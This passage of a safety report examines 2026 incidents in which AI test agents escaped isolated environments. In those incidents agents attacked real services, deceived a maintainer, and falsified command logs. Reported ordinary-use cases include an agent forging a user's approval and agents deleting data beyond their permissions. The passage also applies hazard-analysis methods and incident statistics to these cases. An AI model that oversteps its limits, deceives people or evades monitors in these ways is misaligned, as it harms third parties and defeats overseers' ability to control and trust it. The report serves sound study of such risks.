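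The evidence is clearest for OpenAI's agents. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and none concluded that it was an intended part of the task. One agent summed up its position as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These findings count against Fortune's (2026) earlier suggestion, in July, that the agents might not even have thought of their work as cheating. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the employee may be right that the agents meant no damage.

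Mythos 5 is the hardest case. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic took this as the explanation for its behaviour. The company has since conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Because written reasoning can be incomplete, Anthropic also ran several experiments.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence the model had seen during one incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised it as real only about 1% of the time. The model could evidently tell the difference, but something about the long run made it read the same evidence differently.

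In another experiment, researchers restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the malicious package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of restarts in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, and in 22% of those restarts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

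These results rule out the simplest explanation, that Mythos 5 misbehaved only because it lacked better evidence, but they don't show that it was lying. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It calls the problem "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was already doing. The experiments are limited because the restarted model inherited a history of questionable actions, which may have made further ones more likely, and because other AI models graded most of the results.

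AISI says that the evidence from its own incident is mixed and that it cannot be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. iTnews quotes the main agent's reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have treated the developers there as characters in the exercise. An agent that has spent many hours inside an invented scenario may not infer, as a person would, that a real website has real users.

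### Did the environments fail, or the models?

Anthropic's first report called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. All three disclosures offer good support for this view. The testers had asked the agents to hack, removed safeguards that customers' versions have, set some impossible tasks, and left the agents running for hours or days without adequate live supervision. The test conditions clearly matter, since OpenAI later found that its standard product instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

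The opposing view is that a well-behaved model would have stopped anyway. Most employees who find a door unlocked by mistake do not steal what is behind it. Anthropic has moved a long way towards this view. It now describes the incidents as failures of operational security combined with two faults in the models: biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

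Anthropic's incidents fit the environmental explanation best. A closed connection would have prevented them, as the company itself believes, and its prompt gave Claude false information. In the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. But the models did not all respond to these conditions in the same way. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company, while the research model stopped. Anthropic at first found this somewhat encouraging because the research model was the newest. Anthropic later found that the research model kept attacking in most restarts from the same run, so stopping may have been luck.

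In AISI's case, the environment explains how the agents reached people, since AISI had deliberately given them access, but not why one of them deceived a maintainer. Faulty prompts affected only some of the runs. The model also seems to have mattered, since Mythos 5 accounted for nearly all of the actions, with 43 runs to GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. But most of those actions came from one agent's campaign and were not independent, which weakens this comparison.

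The environmental explanation is least convincing for OpenAI, because the company had isolated its agents and tested the isolation, and the agents still got through by finding unknown flaws. It is fair to criticise the shared package server and the lack of monitoring. But if a secure environment must withstand a determined and highly capable model, the model's behaviour is part of the explanation. OpenAI points out that some agents left the board or objected to particular tactics, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. More than 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined in, and none tried to alert a human.

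Wijk and colleagues cannot settle the dispute, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training. They also could not question the research model that did most of the damage. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to review the transcripts, but it had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Each incident seems to have required both a flawed test environment and poor judgement by the model, and these failures seem to need different remedies. Testers can check before a run whether a connection is closed. Nobody can yet check a model's judgement nearly as well, and Anthropic admits that its testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Testers should therefore repair the environments first. They should not take a repaired environment as evidence that the model is safe,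 because they can't see on a closed network what the model would have done on an open one.

### What the three organisations changed

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all use of the research model five days later. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company is rebuilding its test environments so that one compromised service is not enough to give access to the internet. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

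OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule addresses the failure on 27 June, when staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company had improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident.

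There are two further reasons for caution about monitoring. The first is that a monitor can be misled. Anthropic tried one that reviews reasoning after the fact, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The second is that an agent may tamper with the record. Wijk and colleagues found falsified command results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all apparently small experiments. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts Wijk and colleagues received. However, the agents showed little tendency to falsify their reasoning, which is the part of the record OpenAI relies on most.

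Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them under new rules. Testers now have to:

- confirm before every test that the environment is closed, unless the test needs internet access
- check that the task has a solution
- tell the model which targets and actions are allowed
- watch each run live and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements about the environment. This change is sensible because an instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open, whereas a false statement gives the model a reason to doubt everything else it sees.

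How long such an instruction stays effective is less certain. In another experiment with Mythos 5, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time after three more steps. Anthropic's incidents involved runs of 10 to 34 hours. A rule that a model reads before it has done anything wrong may stay effective longer than a reminder given halfway through an attack, and OpenAI's results with its product instructions suggest that standing rules can help a great deal. Live monitoring is still necessary in case these rules become less effective during a run.

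Anthropic has given METR access to its transcripts and staff to independently investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. AISI also intends to have METR review its own case.

AISI no longer grants internet access in these tests by default, and its staff must justify each decision to allow it. It is adding finer controls over what agents can reach, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. AISI had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It is now reviewing its past tests for similar behaviour that it missed.

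## How do analysts find the hazard before an incident?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered the weaknesses in their tests only after agents had reached real systems or people. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power try to find weaknesses earlier through hazard analysis, working through a design on paper to see how it could lead to harm. Some analysts follow chains of failures, while others look for ways a system could become dangerous without any part breaking.

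AI companies were slow to adopt either approach, at least in public. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from established industries. They judged that the techniques would not be enough for catastrophic risks, but that AI companies should at least study them. Two years later, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius found that some leading developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts, but none described a systematic method.

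### Following chains of failures

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts with a bad outcome and works backwards to everything that could cause it. For the bookkeeping firm, the outcome might be the permanent loss of a month's invoices. For that to happen, the agent has to attempt the deletion, its account has to allow it, and the firm has to lack a working backup. The attempt could come from a dishonest employee, a supplier's hidden instruction, or the agent's own error or choice. The tree then reduces to one line:

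loss = (employee OR supplier OR agent) AND permission AND no backup

Each of three combinations is enough to cause the loss, and all of them include the permission and the missing backup. The firm can therefore block every route on the tree by fixing either one, and it doesn't need to decide which of the three causes is most likely. An event tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with the attempted deletion and traces what happens if each safeguard holds or fails.

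In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst goes through the system part by part and lists how each part could fail, why, what would follow, and how anyone would notice. For the agent's account, the analyst would record that it might allow deletion because somebody copied the wrong settings, and that nobody would notice until the agent tried to delete something. FMEA is good at exposing silent failures like this one because the analyst has to consider how each failure would be detected.

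*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies FMEA to training meant to align a model with its developers' intentions. The failure is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share those intentions. The cause is training that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for. In an extended version of the analysis, the chance of detection is "extremely low". This entry is much harder to act on than the one about the account, because nobody has a reliable way to inspect a model for deception.

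Khlaaf objects that engineers developed these techniques for hardware, whose electronic components fail at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software fails because of flaws in its design, so counting random failures will not reveal them. Machine learning adds another difficulty because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can split a power grid into generators and transformers with known failure rates, but cannot split a neural network this way. A model may also fail in ways its designers did not know were possible.

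These objections apply mainly to calculating failure rates and to using the techniques inside a model. The bookkeeping firm's tree identified two useful repairs without failure rates. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a wider version of FMEA that covers tools, human and organisational processes, and communication between agents. The causes it includes range from unclear escalation paths to automation bias, people's tendency to trust what a machine tells them. But even with a longer list of possible failures, the analyst is still looking for something that has failed.

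### Controllers, actions and feedback

Suppose the bookkeeping firm lets its agent delete duplicate invoices if a clerk approves each deletion. The clerk checks every request against a list that the accounting software produces overnight. At noon a colleague deletes one of two identical invoices. An hour later the agent asks to delete the other, which the list still shows as a duplicate, and the clerk approves. The software and the agent have worked as designed, and both employees have followed the rules, but the firm has lost an invoice.

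Analysts can find problems like this with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). They draw the system as a set of controllers, which are people, teams or programs that give instructions, and the processes they control. Controllers act on a process through control actions, such as approving a deletion, and get feedback from it, such as the list of duplicates. Controllers can make mistakes when their picture of the process is out of date, as the clerk's was. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) traces the method to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who held that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component.

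Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to study a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They assumed the company already has substantial safeguards. It monitors its agents, has staff review the agents' code before adding it to the company's own, and runs at least some agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The system has three controllers. A software engineer instructs the agent, changes its permissions and can shut it down. An oversight team can also shut it down, or replace its output with a trusted model's. The third controller is the agent itself, because it writes code and runs commands.

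The analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes the company would find unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues list six and concentrate on two, the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They mostly leave out harm to the public to keep the analysis manageable, so a regulator would probably start from a different list.

Analysts next identify the hazards, which in STPA are dangerous states of the system. Carlucci and colleagues list eight. In H-1, the agent has permissions that its task does not require. The bookkeeping agent's account was in this state from the day the administrator copied the settings. In H-4, the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. AISI was arguably in this state when it kept allowing open internet access it had judged acceptable for earlier, weaker models. Other hazards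 include agents that work faster than their overseers can respond, and systems that nobody can safely shut down.

The analyst then turns each hazard into constraints, which state what the company must prevent, what it must do if prevention fails, and how it must recover:

| | H-1: permissions exceed the task | H-4: safeguards do not match the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Limit permissions to the minimum for the current task | Keep safeguards at or above the model's actual capabilities and autonomy |
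| Correct | Detect the excess and revoke it before the agent uses it | Detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
| Recover | Undo what the agent did with the excess, including any accounts it created | Halt the model, audit its actions, repair the harm, and validate the safeguards before restarting |

Least privilege covers only the top entry for H-1. The other two require the company to plan for someone failing to apply it.

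### A shutdown that comes too late

For every control action, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. A controller might fail to take it, take it when it does harm, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for the wrong length of time. For the oversight team's power to shut down an agent, Carlucci and colleagues list three unsafe control actions:

- not shutting down an agent that is producing harmful output
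- shutting down an agent that is working normally
- shutting down an agent only after it has produced harmful output.

There is no entry for duration, presumably because a shutdown happens all at once. Shutting down an agent that is behaving normally can interrupt a job after the agent has removed the old files and before it has put the new ones in place. A false alarm can also make staff less willing to act on the next alarm.

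The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could come about. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250 scenarios, verified them, and had a separate instance of the model group them into 35 general patterns. Four of the patterns apply to a late shutdown by the oversight team:

- The team sees the need to act, but the company's decision procedure takes too long.
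- The warning is late or gets lost on its way to the team.
- The warning arrives but is buried in routine data.
- Automated systems have already picked up the harmful output and passed it on.

In none of these does the shutdown command itself have to fail. The command works, but it is useful only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time the agent needs to do harm

In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used, the companies that gave a figure said a person looked at flagged activity roughly 30 minutes after an interaction ended. Some agents worked for hours or a whole day. If an agent leaks a file ten minutes into a four-hour session, monitoring begins only when the session ends, and a person looks 30 minutes later, the file will have been outside the company for 4 hours and 20 minutes by then.

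Carlucci and colleagues derive safety requirements from hazards rather than from individual unsafe actions. They link the late shutdown to H-4, among other hazards, so the requirement is to detect the mismatch and strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If a new model can do damage faster than the team can respond, the company has to speed up the team's response or give the agent less freedom.

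A more specific requirement appears under H-6, the hazard of agents outpacing their overseers. The company must slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up. This gives the team more time, and it may be easier than making a committee decide faster. Carlucci and colleagues do not link the late shutdown to H-6, although it seems to fit better there than under H-4.

OpenAI's incident includes two of the unsafe actions. Staff let the test continue after the June alert, and the company stopped it only after the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out severe alerts directly addresses a slow decision procedure. The match does not prove that STPA would have prevented the breach, since a known incident is easy to match to one of 35 patterns. But a company that had analyzed the risk of a late shutdown beforehand would at least have had to ask who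 could stop a test and how quickly.

### Controls with no named owner

Carlucci and colleagues also examined whether published documents identify who is responsible for each control. They combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with system cards, risk reports and the relevant laws into one description of a typical company. They checked this description using a method related to STPA and designed for early plans, and found about 50 incomplete or inconsistent points.

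Four tasks had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may reach
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

The documents described how four other controls work (access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated security tests of code changes, and sandboxes) but not who writes and updates their rules. The omission matters because a sandbox is only as strict as its rules. If staff grant one reasonable exception a week, each may pass review individually, but nobody is responsible for noticing that 52 have accumulated after a year.

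The documents also named someone who could expand a model's use before a full audit but, according to Carlucci and colleagues, nobody with equivalent power to reduce it. This finding looks weaker than the others because their own table of controls lists an executive safety officer who can restrict deployment as well as authorise it.

None of this shows that the controls are absent. A company may have an owner for every task without saying so publicly, and it may withhold some details for security reasons. Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that any owners are missing. They assumed that the company followed any practice universal in the industry, even if the documents did not mention it. They checked their other requirements against outside evidence, such as whistleblowers' accounts, and marked a requirement "unknown" when the evidence was inconclusive. Each unknown then became something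 for companies to disclose.

The gaps are more troubling where the law imposes a duty, such as California's requirement to assess the risks of internal use, because outsiders should be able to check that somebody is responsible. A company could close many of the gaps by publishing a few job titles, but that would not show that the controls work. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board, even though they were in charge of the July outage.

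### Safeguards that weaken together

Even with clear owners, safeguards can weaken through ordinary work. To look for this, Carlucci and colleagues used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), in which an analyst considers how small, normal variations in different people's work might combine. They describe four patterns:

- Under pressure to be productive, staff grant more exceptions, drop alert rules that have never caught anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Several safeguards then weaken at once.
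- The company switches to a new model overnight, but its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- Code and tests written by the agent gradually become the standard by which reviewers judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and end up checking whether the code fits the explanation.

The first pattern is a problem for layered defences. Three safeguards in a fault tree give much less protection if the same deadline weakens all of them than if they fail independently.

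FRAM has two limitations here. Its users are supposed to observe how people really work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions of how people are meant to work. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

### Searching by capability, knowledge, affordance and impact

STPA requires a fairly clear picture of one particular system, which a developer may not have if its model could end up in thousands of products. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a broader search, adapted from the probabilistic risk assessments that engineers use in nuclear power and aerospace. It covers the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its affordances, and the areas of life where harm could occur.

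PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* breaks these headings down further. An assessor would look for the bookkeeping agent's excess permission under "Access Control" and "Tool Accessibility", two of the taxonomy's six operational affordances. The assessor reviews the hazards already listed under each heading and adds any that are specific to the system. Like the ARC risk register, the taxonomy is a starting point, but it also covers effects on society and the natural world.

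Wisakanto and colleagues recommend three exercises for finding less obvious hazards. In the first, the assessor imagines one aspect of the system at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same. Suppose the bookkeeping agent keeps its read-only account but runs on a far more capable model. It still could not delete anything, but it might be able to work out from the invoices which customers were close to bankruptcy. In the second, the assessor considers both what the system might do badly and what it might do too well. In the third, the assessor looks for pairs of aspects that are more dangerous together. The six affordances alone make 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, so for larger groups they rely on known or imaginable threats instead of trying to check every combination.

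Each hazard then becomes an early link in a pathway. Examples of this link include "circumvention of safety guidelines" and "bypass of security controls". In the bookkeeping case, the pathway would run from the agent's access to a delete function, through the initial hazard described in the first section, to missing invoices that nobody notices until the backups have expired, and then to lost income. Assessors can still use older techniques to trace a pathway, working forwards with an event tree or backwards with a fault tree. They then assign each pathway to broad bands of severity and likelihood.

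Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, and would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is reasonable for a first search, but an engineer will not learn from a mediocre answer which setting to change. They also acknowledge that assessors may focus on the categories they are given and miss anything that does not fit. The framework's workbook was an early version still in initial user testing.

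### What each method would have caught

| Method | Good at finding | Main judgement required | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Combinations of failures behind a known outcome | Which outcome to start from | Outcomes nobody considered; harm without a failure |
| FMEA | Defects in single parts, including silent ones | How to divide the system into parts | Interactions between working parts |
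| STPA | Missing or mistimed decisions and poor feedback | Where the system ends and who controls what | Anything absent from the diagram |
| FRAM | Safeguards that weaken together | Which everyday variations matter | Deliberate evasion |
| Wisakanto and colleagues' search | Hazards across many uses and areas of impact | Which imagined hazards are plausible | Detail within any one pathway |

The 2026 incidents roughly show how these differences matter in practice, though every method looks better in hindsight. Anthropic's open internet connection is the easiest case. An FMEA entry for the connection would have included the failure mode "open when it should be closed", and the analyst would then have had to say how anyone would notice the failure. With STPA, the analyst would have had to identify who confirmed that the connection was closed, which is what Anthropic and its contractor had misunderstood.

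The hazard in AISI's case is harder to find by looking for a broken part, because the internet access worked as the testers intended. STPA would have been more useful, since H-4 directs attention to safeguards that have not kept up with the model. The broader search might also have worked, because an assessor would have had to imagine the worst a capable agent could do with open access.

Most analysts would probably have missed the hazard in OpenAI's package server. An FMEA would list outages and perhaps break-ins, but it would leave out the server storing messages for agents, because that isn't a failure in any ordinary sense. An analyst using STPA would have seen the danger only by drawing a channel between agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another. The incident involved about 1,200 agents, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their STPA-based framework does not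 yet fully cover systems with several AI agents.

STPA has a reputation for being slow and expensive. Mylius counters with a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google concluded that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though it made this judgement in hindsight and about the reliability of online services, not AI. Five months of part-time work is little for a company that runs thousands of agents, but the bookkeeping firm could learn most of what it needs by spending an afternoon on a fault tree.

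Language models can reduce the effort of hazard analysis, but Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a model to suggest scenarios can skew which ones people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such tools and identifies hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis, or a report released with known errors. An AI company has particular reason for caution if the model suggesting hazards is closely related to the one under analysis, because the two may share blind spots.

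### What if analysts list different hazards?

Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different diagrams and list different hazards. For example, someone else might well have linked the late shutdown to H-6. A critic could fairly ask why anyone should rely on a method whose results depend on who uses it.

Two analysts can list different hazards and both be right, unlike two surveyors who report different areas for the same field. If one analyst lists the bookkeeping agent's excess permission and the other lists the missing backup, the firm should fix both. The methods also leave a record that others can challenge. In STPA, analysts trace every unsafe action to a hazard and every hazard to a loss, so a critic can point to the step that seems mistaken.

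Wisakanto and colleagues have team members estimate risks separately, then compare their reasoning where the estimates differ widely. This can reveal a pathway that some of them overlooked. They don't have to agree, and the team keeps the highest estimate that someone can justify. Mylius adds that numbers would not necessarily be more objective, because there is little data on AI failures and none on unprecedented ones.

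But the critic is right that a company cannot present its list as proof that it has found every hazard. A company can also shorten the list by defining the system's boundary to exclude an inconvenient hazard. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that developers can do the same in a safety case by defining the context too narrowly, and they consider independent incentives for assessors crucial.

A company could estimate how much it has missed by asking two teams to analyse the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, which makes 25 different hazards in all. Biologists use overlaps of this kind to estimate the size of animal populations, and the same calculation gives a total of

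20 × 15 / 10 = 30

so the teams have probably missed at least five. The real number is likely to be higher, because the formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, whereas the obvious ones tend to end up on both lists. The teams would also have to agree on when two differently worded entries describe the same hazard. If only three hazards had appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 100, and the company would know that its search had barely begun.

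## How often does it happen, and how severe is it?

To decide which hazards to deal with first, a company needs some idea of how often each one occurs and how much harm it could do. Rates are hard to calculate from collections of known incidents, even though these seem the obvious place to look.

### METR's catalogue

METR, two of whose staff helped to investigate OpenAI's agents, publishes *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against their user's intention. In June 2026 it held 44 incidents:

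| Where METR found them | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Its own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each incident for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, which is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up it gets past routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier. (Seven of the incidents come from Opus 4.7's own system card, so the model was presumably grading itself in those cases.)

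Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. Some incidents came close to what an agent would need for a minimal "rogue deployment" (AI running without people's permission). But METR thought agents were far from able to keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR also found that no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it would leave out any in which an agent successfully erased the evidence. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

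The catalogue gives no rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the 44 incidents came from. METR also chose which incidents to include. It judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, and kept the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review. It left out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour.

Readers also cannot use the catalogue to rank companies. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 incidents from public sources, but it also publishes long system cards that describe such incidents, and a company that published nothing would have contributed none. The catalogue does show that certain behaviour is possible, which is enough for a company to know what its safeguards should be able to handle.

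### Reports from ordinary use

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched for similar behaviour in everyday AI use, using screenshots and shared chat links posted on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also count "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disregarding an instruction, because it may be a precursor to scheming.

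A keyword search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of its evidence, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents. In an earlier test on 52 posts, Opus's scores matched the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers' scores matched each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

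Several incidents are clear cases of circumvention. An agent that could not delete files in the usual way found another way. After its operator revoked its access to a chat service, another agent took over a different agent's account and kept posting. OpenAI's coding agent Codex recognised that it was in read-only mode and wrote a file anyway. Claude got around human approval by inventing a message from its user approving the release of a website. It released the website and then claimed that the user had written the message.

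Not all of the 698 incidents are circumventions, because the count includes agents that merely made up results. It also leaves out jailbreaks and other misuse by users, which the researchers told the scoring model to exclude. Nearly three quarters of the incidents (516) got the minimum score of 5, which means the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor, or the post's credibility was in some doubt.

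The finding that attracted most attention was the growth. The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold over the same period, so more talk about misbehaving AI does not easily explain the rise. More use of AI agents might. Several popular agents came out during those five months, and

change in rate = change in incidents / change in use

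If people used agents three times as much by the end of the period, and reported the same share of incidents, then the rate per use rose about 1.6-fold. If they used agents ten times as much, the rate halved. Posts on X can't show which happened, because people rarely post about agents that follow instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use or changes in reporting could account for the increase. They are more confident that the true number of incidents is higher than their count, because many users never notice such behaviour and many professional programmers are not free to publish what they see at work.

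Most of the harm was minor or easy to repair, with some exceptions. One coding agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' submissions. Another agent sent about $270,000 worth of cryptocurrency tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. An agent inside Amazon's cloud business deleted an environment to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage.

These more damaging cases were also the hardest to attribute to scheming, because an agent that misread its instructions could have done the same. The distinction matters for prediction because better models should misread fewer instructions but could scheme more effectively. A screenshot is rarely enough to tell the two causes apart. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that existing reporting processes are not sufficient for understanding incidents with agents,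 and that structured information such as the user's prompts would help establish their causes.

### Counting the uneventful sessions

Measuring a rate requires also examining the sessions in which nothing went wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an attempt to do this with 8,600 transcripts of real coding work, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from the researchers' own coding agents. The researchers built judges to look for overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task done, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without its user's permission.

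The judges found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. If a company's programmers ran 1,000 similar sessions a day, it could expect severe evasion in about 19 of them. These figures describe only the people and projects in one dataset. They are also weak evidence about which model is safest because, according to the post, each model ran on a different, non-random part of the data.

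When behaviour is this rare, a judge's mistakes can also distort the result. Suppose a judge catches every real case but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent sessions. If about 91 of 10,000 sessions contained real evasion, the judge would flag those 91 and about 99 innocent ones. The measured rate would then be 1.9%, when the true rate was 0.9%. A judge that missed real cases would make the measured rate too low.

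Mills (2026) reported in Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to bypass guardrails, escape sandboxes and avoid monitors. Some attempts had failed, and most were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. Mills also noted that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of incidents produces a large total. The total depends on how much a company tests as well as on how its models behave, so a company could lower it by testing less.

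Multiplying the rate of incidents in one setting by the number of sessions in another gives a misleading total. According to Mills, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs that Anthropic had designed so that the model could not solve the task without escaping. Few customers set tasks like that, so taking 1.5% of customers' sessions would not give a meaningful estimate of how many involve escape attempts.

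### What 10 runs out of 122 can support

The UK institute's test, in which agents targeted real developers, has a proper denominator. AISI ran its challenge 122 times and found out-of-scope actions in 10 runs, or 8.2%. But the runs were divided among seven models, and the average hides large differences between them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
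| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The figure of nine runs follows from what AISI reports, though AISI does not state it. The only two models involved were Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run. The 8.2% is therefore not the rate for any one model. It would probably have been higher if AISI had given Mythos 5 a larger share of the runs, even if every model had behaved the same.

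Even the separate shares are uncertain. If the runs were independent, the 95% Wilson intervals would be about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models averaged about nine runs each. A model as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an incident, so having no incidents in so few runs is weak evidence that a model is safer.

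The runs were also not independent, because later agents reused accounts and other material that an earlier one had left for them. Each of those later runs counts as a separate incident in the table, though it might not have become one if the earlier agent had left nothing behind. In the extreme case, nine runs could result from one agent's decision, with the other eight agents following its lead. The intervals above are therefore too narrow, and working out by how much would require tracing which agents used what.

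The settings were also unusual, with the cyber filters off, open internet access and some faulty prompts. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. The chance that Mythos 5 will invent false identities while reconciling an accountant's invoices is presumably far lower than 21%, but the test gives no way of calculating it.

The count does support a comparison within the test. Under the same general conditions, Mythos 5 overstepped in a larger share of runs than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Shared material may have inflated the gap, but it is wide enough to deserve investigation. The count also gives AISI reason to expect further incidents if it repeated the test unchanged.

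### What no incidents in 300 runs can support

Suppose testers run the bookkeeping agent 300 times, each run is independent, and it never deletes anything it should keep. The firm might conclude that the agent is safe. But if the agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or about one in 20. By the usual 95% standard, then, the testers can rule out only rates above about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut for this, called the rule of three: after n independent runs with no events, the highest rate that remains plausible is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

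Whether 1% is low depends on how often the firm uses the agent. If the agent works every evening and fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

1 − 0.99^365 ≈ 0.97

The rule of three also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, a rate of about 2% is still plausible after the same 300 runs. This is a realistic worry, since Anthropic's first review missed an incident.

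More test runs do not help if they differ from real use. Testers could run the agent 30,000 times on tidy ledgers and learn very little about what it does with a hostile email. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, as Kumarage and colleagues suspect some do, more tests only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested.

### When three safeguards fail together

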